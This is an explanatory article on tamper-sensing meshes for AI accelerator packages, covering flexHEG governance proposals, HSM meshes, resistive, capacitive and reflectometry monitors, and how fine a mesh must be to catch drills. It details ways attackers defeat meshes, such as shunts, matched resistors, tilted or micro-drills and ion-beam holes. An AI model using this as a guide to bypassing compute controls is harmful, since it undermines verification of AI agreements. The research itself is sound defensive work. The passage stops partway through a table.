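# Tamper-sensing meshes in the substrates, lids and underfill of AI accelerator packages

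## What is a tamper-sensing mesh, and why put one inside an AI chip package?

A tamper-sensing mesh is a pattern of fine conductive traces that covers a surface, usually the wall of an enclosure, so that anyone who drills, cuts or peels through the surface also damages a trace. A monitor circuit measures the traces and, when the measurement changes by more than ordinary drift, triggers a tamper response, which may erase secret keys or permanently disable the device. Hardware security modules (HSMs), the sealed computers that store and use cryptographic keys for banks and governments, have used such meshes for decades.

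Since about 2024, a fairly small group of researchers has proposed similar protection for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. A bank wants to keep thieves out of the HSM it owns, but an accelerator might one day carry a circuit that enforces a rule on its owner, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The owner would then have the strongest reason to open the accelerator, and would have it in a private building for years. One place to put the mesh is the accelerator's package, the flat assembly of silicon, resin and copper that holds the processor and its memory.

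The simplest mesh is a single trace that winds back and forth across the surface. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes monitor circuits that measure the trace's resistance or capacitance, either of which changes when someone disrupts the trace. The monitor circuit and the component that responds to tampering must also sit behind the mesh, or an attacker could cut the wire between them. Both need power at all times, including during storage and shipping, so designers usually add a battery. The alternative to constant power is to derive a key from the mesh's electrical irregularities each time the device starts, so that damage to the mesh also destroys the key.

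### The package, from bottom to top

An accelerator looks like one chip but contains dozens of separate pieces of silicon, called dies. One example is AMD's Instinct MI455X, launched on July 23, 2026.

At the bottom, a grid of solder balls joins the package to the circuit board and brings in power and data. The package substrate sits above the balls. It is a layered board, usually organic, with copper wiring in its layers and vertical conductors called vias between them. Above the substrate is the interposer, a much thinner wiring layer that links the compute dies to the memory. It used to be one sheet of silicon large enough to hold every die. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, AMD has now switched to CoWoS-L, a method from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that uses small slices of silicon instead of the full sheet. A resin called underfill fills the gap between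 a die and the surface beneath it, and keeps the solder joints from cracking when the parts heat up and expand at different rates.

The MI455X has eight compute dies, four on top of each of two larger dies that hold cache memory and the internal network. Each larger die connects to six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. Each HBM stack is a pile of memory dies beside the compute dies in the same package. Two more dies handle traffic in and out. AMD lists 432 GB of memory in the 12 stacks and 320 billion transistors in all.

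Packages this large bend as they heat and cool. A stiffener ring, a frame bonded to the edge of the substrate, helps keep them flat, but they can tolerate little additional warping. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* relays Taiwanese press reports that warping in a planned four-die package kept the compute dies from making proper contact with the substrate. A mesh layer that changed the package's stiffness or thermal expansion could cause the same problem.

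The lid is a plate, usually copper, that covers the other parts and carries heat to the cooler. The MI455X uses direct liquid cooling. Some packages have no lid, so the cooler rests on the dies. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explores CoWoP* reported that NVIDIA was considering a design with neither substrate nor lid, in which the interposer connects directly to the motherboard. This design, which was reported rather than announced, would remove two of the obvious places for a mesh.

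AMD's specification for the MI455X gives no outer dimensions or power draw. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* lists an older AMD accelerator, with eight memory stacks, at 76.8 by 72.0 mm and 4.9 mm thick. That is about 55 square centimeters per face, or 125 for both faces and the edges, and a package with twelve stacks presumably has more area to cover. Petrie and Aarne give a power draw of up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200, from the generation before Rubin. mirrorfrog's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform Deep Dive* gives about 1,800 watts for Rubin, the 2026 generation, but it is an unsigned blog post and its die count disagrees with other accounts, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Most of that heat leaves through the top of the package, which makes it harder to put a mesh there.

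### What an intruder could gain

While a model runs, its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) stream from the HBM to the compute dies. On the MI455X, this connection is 24,576 bits wide, with 2,048 bits for each stack, according to ServeTheHome. Someone who could probe those lines might read weights or training data, and current products mostly encrypt other routes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode in which NVIDIA's hardware encrypts the PCIe link to the host processor and the NVLink connections between accelerators, all of which run outside the package. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for defending AI labs against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues ask for tamper protection of the compute cores and the accelerator's memory because data there is unencrypted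 during computation.

Encrypting the memory traffic too would still leave the compute dies exposed, because they have to decrypt the data to use it. It would also take computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would use roughly 11% of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second available on NVIDIA's older H100, assuming about 75 operations per byte and 3 terabytes per second of traffic. The same calculation for the MI455X, with 23.3 terabytes per second and 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit integer operations per second, gives about 35%. This is probably an overestimate, since a dedicated encryption circuit should do the job more efficiently than general-purpose arithmetic units, and the MI455X is four times faster at 8-bit floating-point work than at integer work.

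A signing key may be more valuable to an attacker than the data. Accelerators use such keys for attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it is running and a remote party checks the signature. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the key a chip uses to attest its location can fake that location. The attacker can destroy the accelerator while extracting the key, because an ordinary computer can then use the key to sign false reports in the chip's name.

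An owner who wants to escape a rule has a harder task, because the accelerator must still work afterwards. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that run at full capacity only with a current license, and note that anyone who bypasses the throttling circuit doesn't need one. The attack doesn't have to touch that circuit. They also warn that an attacker could take an accelerator apart into compute dies, memory and interposer and reassemble it. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data center use.

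The tamper response needed depends on what the attacker wants. Erasing the keys fast enough stops an attacker who wants to steal them, but it may not stop an owner who wants unrestricted use of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware with a key that tampering would destroy, but one leaked copy of the firmware would unlock every device. So they also list ways to destroy the chip. Capacitors could discharge an excessive voltage into it. Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that close once and never reopen, could be spread through the silicon and leave it inoperable. The most experimental option is a layer of nanothermite, a reactive powder, that would burn the die.

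Because this response destroys the chip, false alarms are expensive. O'Gara and colleagues observe that even a low false-alarm rate per chip adds up in a cluster of thousands. If each accelerator averaged one false alarm every thousand years, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about a hundred working accelerators a year.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed case for enclosing accelerators comes from a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part report on it. In the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using the hardware itself to check whether states are keeping to agreed limits on AI development. They reason that each state might accept limits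 if it could check that its rivals kept to the same ones, but that inspections could expose military and commercial secrets.

FlexHEG has two main components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is small and auditable, ideally with an open-source design. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. It could certify, for example, that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as stopping the accelerator if the owner skipped a required firmware update. The secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and all of the accelerator's memory. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside and optionally blows a large number of microscopic fuses on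 the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

Some uses don't need the destructive version. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure, on which an inspector can see the damage afterwards, is enough for claims about what an accelerator has done. Promises about future use would need the destructive version, because a state that no longer cared about detection could open its accelerators and keep using them unless the enclosure disabled them first.

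Petrie and Aarne leave open how large the enclosure should be. It could hold a single chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or, in the extreme, an entire data center. They see several advantages in enclosing a single chip. A smaller enclosure has less surface where a flaw could be left, and breaking into it gives an attacker one accelerator, while breaking into an enclosed rack such as NVIDIA's NVL72 would give them 72. The manufacturer can install a chip-level enclosure early in the supply chain. Petrie and Aarne would also prefer that nobody open the enclosure after it is sealed, which is harder to ensure with more accelerators inside because one of them is more likely to fail. Tampering with logic on the chip would also likely require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam machine, which removes and deposits material at microscopic scale.

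Chip-scale enclosures would take years to deploy and make cooling harder. They have to be built in at the factory, so they need the manufacturer's cooperation and cannot be added to accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding hardware changes to all leading designs would take one to four years. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. Enclosures around whole trays or racks could arrive sooner because they depend less on the details of each accelerator. Cooling is also easier with a larger enclosure, which can contain the cooler and let the liquid pass through its wall, whereas a boundary between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Petrie and Aarne lean towards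 using both, with the outer enclosure making it harder to bring tools up to the inner one.

"Chip-scale" is a loose term here. Petrie and colleagues want all of the accelerator's memory within the enclosure, and the HBM shares a package with the compute dies, so the package is the smallest boundary that meets their requirement. A mesh over the compute dies alone would leave the lines to the HBM outside it.

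### How ready is the technology?

O'Gara and colleagues, writing after a workshop in August 2024, caution that adapting secure enclosures to AI hardware "may require substantial work" because much of the existing research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers that use little power. Accelerators draw hundreds of watts, run at gigahertz speeds and combine several dies in one package. They add that researchers have not extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on such chips and may struggle to do so without help from the chip designers, though reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) might be used instead for some tests. Their assessment carries some weight because Vincent Immler, a co-author, had earlier worked on a tamper-sensing envelope that needs no battery.

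Most of the more hopeful estimates are for something easier than a mesh in a package. Scher and Thiergart judged that a version of flexHEG retrofitted to existing chips could be designed and tested in under two years. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap, for an effort costing $10 million to $100 million, begins with a tamper-evident enclosure that would use seals, locks and cameras and might be ready to deploy in one to three years. They suggest a separate project for an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state, and think governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether it is feasible. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, comes closer to the package-level idea, with an enclosure and guarantee processor added directly to AI chips. It proposes a three-year program that would cost about $30 million, end with a mature prototype and leave production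 to industry.

These opinions are not independent, because Petrie also co-wrote the O'Gara paper and the IFP essay refers readers to the flexHEG reports as its author's own work. None of the timelines is based on a trial of a mesh in an accelerator package. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips.

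Public descriptions of current accelerators give little sign that manufacturers are adding tamper sensors. AMD (2026) names "advanced security" among the strengths of its MI400 series in the launch statement, but its specification for the MI455X lists no tamper sensor. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A sensor's absence from a specification sheet is weak evidence, though, because manufacturers may not disclose such features. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the tamper protection in even the most highly certified HSMs, whose makers probably prefer to keep it quiet. Such secrecy would not suit flexHEG, because rival governments would have to inspect the enclosure's design before relying on it.

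## How do the meshes in hardware security modules sense an intrusion?

The first HSMs for banks had switches under the lid instead of a mesh. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes how manufacturers wired the key memory's power supply through these switches, so opening the lid erased the keys. An attacker could cut through the case instead, so later designs added light sensors and tilt switches. By about 2000, the better products also set their core in hard, opaque resin. Anderson thinks resin alone is inadequate against someone who has time alone with the device, because patient scraping will eventually expose a chip to a probe.

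The most expensive devices had a sensor inside the barrier. In the mid-1980s IBM wound thin nichrome wire loosely around the electronics of its μABYSS system and embedded it in epoxy. Milling or etching would probably break the wire, but an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away until the wire showed, then connect a shunt around the part to be cut. A later model, the 4753, used a membrane printed with conductive ink. Its successor, the 4758, had four overlapping zigzag patterns of conductive traces in a urethane sheet. IBM potted the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker would have trouble even finding the traces.

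### The resistance of a loop

The monitor circuit usually measures the resistance of the mesh by sending a small current through its trace and measuring the voltage across it. A trace of length L, width w and thickness t has a resistance R = ρL/(wt), where ρ is the resistivity of the material. Cutting the trace makes the resistance effectively infinite. Shaving it reduces w and raises the resistance a little, while bridging two neighboring stretches shortens the current's path and lowers the resistance. The simplest monitors check only whether current still flows, and better ones trigger the tamper response when the resistance leaves a permitted range.

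The circuit can be very small. Thales' *Mesh Sensor*, a design block that chipmakers can build into their own chips, has 16 inputs, each with a low and a high threshold. In a 65-nanometer process, which is old by the standards of AI chips, it takes up less than 0.1 mm², typically draws less than 4 microamperes and detects a change within 100 microseconds. At 4 microamperes it would use about 35 milliampere-hours a year, so a common coin cell, which holds around 220 milliampere-hours, could run it for roughly six years, ignoring self-discharge and the power that the key memory needs.

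Small amounts of damage are much harder to detect this way. A single copper trace, 100 µm wide with 100 µm gaps, would have to be about 28 meters long to cover one 55 cm² face of AMD's MI300X package. If a drill removed half the trace's width over a length of 300 µm, the total resistance would rise by about 11 parts per million. Warming the copper by three thousandths of a degree would have the same effect. A monitor with fixed thresholds would either miss such a nick or raise false alarms constantly. Splitting the mesh into shorter loops and comparing them would help, because neighboring loops warm up together.

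A resistance measurement also misses anything that doesn't touch the trace, such as a thin probe that passes through a gap. Resistance is easy to imitate, too. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) point out in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that an attacker could measure a trace while the device is off and replace it with a matched resistor, which would be difficult for the monitor to detect.

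A battery makes these problems worse. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that a battery-backed monitor can respond instantly but has too little power to make very sensitive measurements.

### Meshes in commercial devices

The best-documented resistive mesh is an envelope that IBM used around its cryptographic coprocessors. *Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology* (Isaacs, Morris et al., 2013) describes it as a joint effort with W. L. Gore & Associates. The package met the physical requirements of FIPS 140-2 level 4, the highest level of a US government standard for cryptographic devices.

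The GORE envelope is a flexible polymer sheet with conductive traces printed on it. Immler and colleagues examined one of IBM's modules and reported that the traces run back and forth on four layers and leave no visible gaps. On the most sensitive layer, neighboring traces are at most 300 µm apart. IBM wrapped the sheet around the whole circuit board, so that it blocked attacks from every angle, and potted it in opaque resin. The traces are hard to make out in X-ray images, and their layout varies between devices, so an attacker can't just open one module to learn the layout of the next. Other sensors inside, including one for light, add further protection.

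HP's Atalla module is much simpler. It has two covers clamped onto the circuit board, and prying them apart releases the pressure and opens several electrical contacts. The mesh inside the covers has traces 1 mm wide with 1 mm gaps, and it forms a single loop with one input and one output, so the layout can't be randomized. Ten batteries keep the monitor running. HP obtained certificates at both level 3 and level 4, which suggests that a level 4 certificate is a poor guide to how fine a mesh is. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find between the two versions was that the level 4 one also erases its keys at extreme temperatures.

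Most tamper-sensing meshes seem to be coarse. Jan Sebastian Götte, a security researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, surveyed about 30 devices and presented the results under the name jaseg in *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild* (2026), a talk at a German hacker conference. Most of the meshes were made with ordinary rigid or flexible circuit-board processes and had features of 0.5 mm or larger. Götte concluded that meshes made by silkscreen printing, the method used for the membranes under keyboards, could match or beat the security of most of the devices. The sample is small, but Immler and colleagues had also found no commercial mesh designed to detect a drill smaller than 300 µm.

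All the battery-backed designs are awkward to transport because the manufacturer has to arm the monitor at the factory, and the cold in an aircraft hold can then trigger a false alarm. Anderson calls temperature the worst source of false alarms, ahead of vibration and electrical interference, and reports buying modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. Manufacturers typically ship such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. Even in service, IBM's 4765 coprocessor is specified for only 10 to 35 °C.

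### Capacitance between crossing electrodes

Two conductors separated by an insulator form a capacitor. Its capacitance is approximately C = εA/d, where A is the area over which the conductors overlap, d is the distance between them and ε is the insulator's permittivity. A capacitive mesh has traces in two layers that cross many times. A drill that removes some of the crossings reduces A, which lowers the capacitance. A nearby metal object can also change the measured capacitance by disturbing the electric field, even without touching the mesh.

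Immler and colleagues, a team from the Fraunhofer research institute AISEC in Germany and DSO National Laboratories in Singapore, built such a mesh into a cover 140 mm square. They wanted to avoid both the battery and the specialized printing of the GORE envelope, so they used standard flexible circuit boards. The cover has five conductive layers and is 243 µm thick in total:

| From outside to inside | Thickness |
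|---|---|
| Grounded shield | 27 µm |
| Bonding and insulation | 52.5 µm |
| Transmitting electrodes | 24 µm |
| Polyimide insulator | 12 µm |
| Receiving electrodes | 24 µm |
| Bonding and insulation | 52.5 µm |
| Grounded shield | 12 µm |
| Polyimide insulator | 12 µm |
| Connectors and wiring | 27 µm |

The cover has 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes, with lines and spaces of 100 µm. They form 256 transmitter-receiver pairs, each with a separate capacitance to measure. The two electrodes in a pair cross at about 1,800 points, and their capacitance is about 50 picofarads, or 27 femtofarads per crossing. The formula above gives nearly the same value, about 25 femtofarads, for a 100 µm square with 12 µm of polyimide.

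The useful information is in the differences between these capacitances, which come from uneven etching and surface roughness. The circuit subtracts neighboring capacitances inside the mesh because the differences are roughly a thousand times smaller than the capacitances themselves, and amplifier errors would swamp them if each capacitance were measured separately. It drives two neighboring transmitting electrodes with 33.3 kHz sine waves of equal size and opposite phase. The two currents arriving at a receiving electrode then cancel, except for a remainder I = 2πf·V·ΔC, where f is the frequency, V the voltage and ΔC the difference between the two capacitances. With a 1-volt drive, a difference of 1 femtofarad would produce about 0.2 nanoamperes. An amplifier converts this current to a voltage. A microcontroller then records eight cycles, which takes about 240 microseconds, and extracts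 the component at 33.3 kHz.

Immler and colleagues aimed for a resolution of 1 femtofarad, fine enough in principle to detect the loss of a single crossing among 1,800. Because the circuit measures the difference between two capacitances, it would miss damage that changed both equally. It therefore also measures each capacitance separately, with a weaker signal, and raises an alarm if one differs from the average by more than 15%. To detect cuts and shorts, it applies a voltage to one end of each transmitting electrode and checks the far ends. If the voltage is missing from the far end of that electrode, the electrode is cut, and if it appears on a different electrode, the two are shorted. The circuit tests the receiving electrodes in a similar way, using a small current.

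When the device starts, it first runs the continuity check. The microcontroller then measures the differences and converts them into a cryptographic key. It subtracts the average of each group, which removes most of the temperature drift, and sorts every value into one of a set of equal intervals. Correction data saved at the factory shifts each value towards the middle of its interval, and an error-correcting code is meant to repair any that still land in the wrong one. If the key is right, it decrypts the device's secrets. The device does not store the key while the power is off, so the cover needs no battery.

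Once the device is running, the monitor compares each new reading with the one taken at startup and with the one just before it. The second comparison catches sudden changes small enough to fall within the allowance for slow drift. Two alarm lines connect the monitor to the protected computer, and one carries pulses at a randomized frequency. The computer erases its secrets when the pulses stop, so cutting the lines doesn't disable the alarm.

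Error correction can prevent the cover from detecting small holes at startup. The key has to come out right almost every time despite noise, aging and humidity, and a code that corrects those errors will also correct the effect of a small enough hole. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) calculates how many capacitances a mesh needs so that an attacker who destroys some and reads the rest still faces the equivalent of a 128-bit key. In one practical scenario, with each value sorted into eight intervals, the minimum was 459. The paper also shows that 1,400 would suffice against two types of attacker, one destroying 18% of the capacitances and the other 36%. The 2019 cover yields 128 differential values, or 256 if a device has one cover on top and a similar one below. Both are below the 459 minimum, even though Immler and colleagues put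 the cover's theoretical randomness at 704 bits.

Other work since 2019 has moved towards a complete HSM. Garb, Obermaier and Ferres designed one called FORTRESS, which combines a capacitive envelope with a dedicated sensor chip and includes procedures for shipping the device and generating a new key later. They describe it as a step towards productive use, which suggests that the approach was not yet ready.

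### Echoes in a trace

Time-domain reflectometry (TDR) sends a pulse along the trace and measures the echoes. A trace above a grounded layer has a characteristic impedance that depends on its width, its distance from the ground and the material between them. Wherever the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, a fraction (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁) of the pulse reflects back. A change from 50 to 55 ohms reflects about 5%. A cut reflects nearly all of the pulse, and a short to ground reflects it inverted. The delay of the echo gives the distance to the change.

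Every trace has many slight irregularities from manufacturing, so its echoes form a fingerprint. An attacker who replaces part of the mesh would have to reproduce both the echoes and the total resistance. Soldering a wire to the trace or touching it with a probe changes the impedance at that point.

Laboratory reflectometers are expensive because the echoes are so brief. Vasile, Svasta and colleagues (2017) built a low-power circuit that sent pulses through a conductive mesh, described in *Active Tamper Detection Circuit Based on the Analysis of Pulse Response*. Götte and Scheuermann (2026) developed the most advanced version, described in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*. Their monitor uses less than €10 in components and has a time resolution better than 200 picoseconds, which they call a 25-fold improvement on previous work. A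 pulse travels about 15 cm per nanosecond in an ordinary circuit board and must make a round trip, so 200 picoseconds corresponds to about 1.5 cm of trace. Two irregularities closer together than that blur into one echo, though the monitor may still register a change in the echo's size.

Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes how the circuit does this with cheap parts. An ordinary microcontroller generates the pulse, and its high-resolution timer sets when a converter samples the returning signal. The converter is much too slow to record a whole echo at once, so the circuit repeats the pulse and samples slightly later each time until it has the full waveform. Götte and Scheuermann sharpened the pulse with the fast amplifiers in an HDMI redriver, a chip that normally compensates for losses in video cables. Software compares each new waveform with the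 stored fingerprint and triggers the response only after enough successive measurements show a significant change.

The meshes were made on plain four-layer circuit boards. Götte and Scheuermann's published design files describe test boards with four meshes each, two per side, and about 120 labeled specimens. The measuring board can electronically disconnect the specimen and record the board's own response, so the researchers can separate the mesh's echoes from the board's. The measuring board is still a laboratory instrument. The researchers soldered four different driver chips onto it by hand to compare them, and the published version of the board has no working driver chip.

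The TDR circuit was sensitive enough to tell apart copies of the same mesh and register the touch of an oscilloscope probe, but it also picked up changes in temperature. In *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base*, Xu, Mauldin and colleagues measured the effect of such disturbances on a related system. Their reflectometer protects the wires between a processor and its memory, using the edges of the ordinary data signal as pulses. Its error rate for recognizing a single wire was below 0.06% at room temperature, 0.14% when the temperature swung between 23 and 75 °C, and up to 0.27% with vibration and sound.

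These error rates are low for identifying a wire but would be far too high for a monitor that destroys a chip. Xu and colleagues' prototype took up to 50 microseconds per decision. At that rate, or 20,000 decisions a second, an error rate of 0.06% would mean about 12 false alarms every second. Requiring many alarms in a row would remove most of the random ones but slow the response. It might not remove false alarms caused by a change in temperature, which can last for minutes and affect every measurement in the row. Xu and colleagues expect monitoring several wires at once to reduce the errors substantially.

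### What a package mesh could inherit

An accelerator package is smaller than most of these enclosures, and the effect of size depends on the sensing method. Immler and colleagues model each of their capacitances as many tiny capacitors in parallel, so the random variation grows with the square root of the number of crossings. The same mesh on a 55 cm² package face would have about 28% as many crossings as their cover. Each measurement would lose about 0.9 bits of randomness, and the total would fall from 704 bits to roughly 590, which is probably tolerable. A bigger concern is that package manufacturers work to tighter tolerances than makers of flexible circuits, which could leave less variation to measure.

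A TDR mesh would need several traces on each face. If the 28-meter trace described earlier were 15 µm thick, it would have a resistance of about 310 ohms. In a 50-ohm line, that resistance would reduce an echo from the far end to about 0.2% of the original pulse, before counting the extra losses at high frequencies. Dividing the trace into 16 equal lengths would raise the echo to nearly 70%.

Powering the monitor is harder, because a package has little room for a battery. The circuit board could supply power through the solder balls, but the owner controls the board and could cut the supply. That would erase keys held in volatile memory, which is safe, but an ordinary power failure in storage would also erase them and disable the accelerator. A key derived from the mesh avoids this problem, which is why O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring the method for AI chips. With the power off, however,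 the package could not blow fuses or destroy the die until someone switched the accelerator on again.

It is not yet known how well these monitors would tolerate the heat and electrical noise in an accelerator package. Immler's group tested its monitor on small microcontroller boards, as did Götte and Scheuermann, whereas a mesh in a package would sit within millimeters of dies that draw a kilowatt or more and whose load changes abruptly. Subtracting group averages cancels the effect of temperature when the whole mesh warms evenly, but an accelerator has hot compute dies next to cooler memory. Designers would probably have to compare only traces that lie close together.

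The monitor circuit looks like the easiest part to transfer. Immler and colleagues used a separate microcontroller for convenience, but thought that integrating it into the protected system would be the most secure and least flexible option. In an accelerator, the circuit could occupy a corner of an existing die and connect to the mesh through the solder bumps under the die. Thales specifies its sensor for silicon temperatures from −40 to 125 °C, and the sensor's area of less than 0.1 mm² is negligible on a die of several hundred mm². A reflectometer could also fit. Xu and colleagues replaced the fast converter with a comparator and a counter, which estimate the voltage from how often the signal exceeds a reference, and their prototype needed only 71 registers and 124 small logic blocks on a reconfigurable chip. With circuits this small, a manufacturer could put one on each of several dies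 and have them exchange heartbeat signals, so that disabling one monitor would set off the others.

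## How fine must a mesh be to catch a drill?

The simplest monitors are certain to detect a hole only if it cuts completely through a trace. Better monitors also respond to partial damage, but designers who want a guarantee usually start with the complete cut, because whether a hole severs a trace depends only on geometry.

### From trace width to hole size

In a single layer of parallel traces of width w, separated by gaps of width s, the best place for an attacker to drill is the middle of a gap. A hole centered there can remove the full width of the gap and most of the width of the trace on each side without severing either trace, if its diameter is less than 2w + s. A hole at least that wide severs a trace wherever it is drilled. If the traces and gaps are equally wide, the limit is 3w.

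A second layer, shifted so that its traces cover the gaps in the first, lowers the limit to 2w. Seen from above, strips of width w fill the surface, alternating between the two layers. The attacker's best spot is the line where two strips meet, but a hole centered there severs both once its diameter reaches 2w. Immler and colleagues give both rules, 3w for a layout with visible gaps and 2w for one without.

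The GORE envelope from IBM's coprocessors leaves no gaps uncovered. Immler and colleagues separated its layers and found that the traces on one layer ran exactly along the gaps in the next, with two more layers of diagonal traces beneath. They estimate that the envelope would reliably detect holes of about 300 µm, which may be optimistic. Their photograph of it beside their own 100 µm cover shows that its traces and gaps are about five times as wide. By the 2w rule, a pair of such layers would guarantee detection only for holes of at least about 1 mm, though the diagonal layers would catch some smaller ones.

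The 2w rule also assumes that the layers line up. If the second layer is off by e, the limit rises to 2w + e, up to 3w. Tilting the drill has much the same effect, because the drill then meets the second layer slightly to one side. With 100 µm traces and 50 µm between layers, an attacker would have to tilt the drill by 63 degrees to pass through the gaps in both. With 10 µm traces and 30 µm between layers, 18 degrees would be enough. The designer of a very fine mesh should probably rely on the 3w rule or add a third layer.

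### Where the 300 µm figure comes from

Immler and colleagues designed their cover to catch holes of 300 µm, partly because of a payment-industry rule. A 2013 edition of the test requirements for card terminals, officially available only under a non-disclosure agreement, specifies a trace width and separation of 6 mil (thousandths of an inch), or 152 µm. Later editions may have changed this figure. Under the 2w rule, traces of this size guarantee detection of holes from 305 µm, but in a single layer they would do so only from about 460 µm.

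They also argue that a smaller hole would be little use to an attacker. The tip of a probing needle is only about 1 µm across, but it is short, and the shaft behind it is about 500 µm thick. Opening a chip inside the enclosure would take a hole 3 to 6 mm wide. Laser holes tend to be cone-shaped, and even one as deep as it is wide would be 243 µm wide in their 243 µm thick cover.

A thin drill also can't drill very deep. Immler and colleagues use a rule of thumb, from a 2008 paper on drilling circuit boards, that a fine drill cuts to a depth of at most 15 times its diameter. A 0.3 mm drill could reach at most 4.5 mm. The circuit board in their enclosure lies 7.4 mm below the outer surface, so they assume that an attacker would need a drill at least 0.5 mm wide.

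That rule was already out of date. In *Development of a micro drill bit with a high aspect ratio* (2010), Fu, Li and Guo of the Chinese drill maker Shenzhen Jinzhou Precision Technology presented a 0.3 mm drill with a 7.2 mm flute, 24 times its diameter. According to Longgang Government Online's *0.01mm micro-drills from Longgang power AI revolution* (2026), the company now makes 0.2 mm drills that cut 10 mm deep, 50 times their diameter, for the thick circuit boards in AI servers, and can make drills as thin as 0.01 mm. The 2026 figures are the company's own claims, reported on a local government's news page. The company sells the drills commercially, so an attacker could presumably buy them.

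Such a 0.2 mm drill could reach the board in the 2019 enclosure, and it is thinner than the 0.3 mm the cover was designed to catch. Immler and colleagues state that a 0.2 mm hole would still certainly break at least one electrode. If the electrodes were straight 100 µm traces crossing at right angles, the chance would be only 75%, because the hole has an even chance of breaking a trace in each of the two layers. The electrodes' actual shape may explain the difference.

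### The shorter distances in a package

In a package, the attacker has much less material to drill through. AMD's MI300X is 4.9 mm thick, so nothing inside it is more than about 2.5 mm from the top or bottom. By the 15-to-1 rule, a 160 µm drill could reach the middle. At 50 to 1, a 50 µm drill could reach it, though the company claiming that ratio does so only for its 0.2 mm drills, and thinner ones may break sooner. To be certain of catching a 50 µm drill, a mesh would need traces about 16 µm wide in a single layer, or 25 µm wide in two well-aligned layers.

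The other arguments for 300 µm are weaker here too. The dies in an accelerator have no packages of their own to open. A mesh in the package might be only tens of micrometers thick, and a laser could get through a mesh that thin without leaving a wide hole. Substrate factories already use lasers to drill 40 to 50 µm holes for vias, according to *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, 2026). The factories drill through one thin layer of resin at a time, but a hole through several layers would probably have to be wider at the top.

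A focused ion beam machine can make holes about a micrometer wide. By the 2w rule, a mesh would need traces about half a micrometer wide to guarantee catching such a hole, and few processes outside a chip factory can make traces that fine.

### What packaging factories can make

Ordinary package substrates already have much finer wiring than any of the HSM meshes described so far. Van Eisden and colleagues, members of an IEEE technical committee, give 9 µm lines and 12 µm spaces for organic substrates, and expect the industry to move towards 5 µm for both. The 9 and 12 µm figures come from a 2021 industry roadmap, so the best factories may do better by now. Redistribution layers, thin wiring layers that spread the connections out from the dies, reach 2 µm lines and spaces because manufacturers build them on flat silicon or glass carriers. Silicon bridges, the small slices that link neighboring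 dies, have lines and spaces below 1 µm. Screen-printed ceramic substrates are coarser, with lines of 30 to 50 µm.

The finest processes don't cover the whole package. A silicon bridge is only a few millimeters across, and a redistribution layer usually extends only under the dies and memory. Some manufacturers are trying to make fine wiring over larger areas. *次世代チップレット向けサブミクロン有機RDLインターポーザーの設計・製造技術開発*, a project summary from Japan's industry ministry (METI), describes how the printing company TOPPAN aims to make 0.5 µm lines and spaces on organic panels of 510 by 515 mm, but it reports no finished interposers.

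The table shows the results of the two rules for these processes and for the meshes from HSMs. The two-layer values hold if the second layer is shifted by exactly half the pitch.

| Mesh or process | Line / space | Hole certain to cut a trace, one layer | Two offset layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP's Atalla module | 1 / 1 mm | 3 mm | 2 mm |
| Most meshes in jaseg's survey | 0.5 mm or more | 1.5 mm or more | 1 mm or more |
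| 2013 payment-industry figure | 152 / 152 µm | 460 µm | 305 µm |
| Immler and colleagues' cover | 100 / 100 µm | 300 µm | 200 µm |
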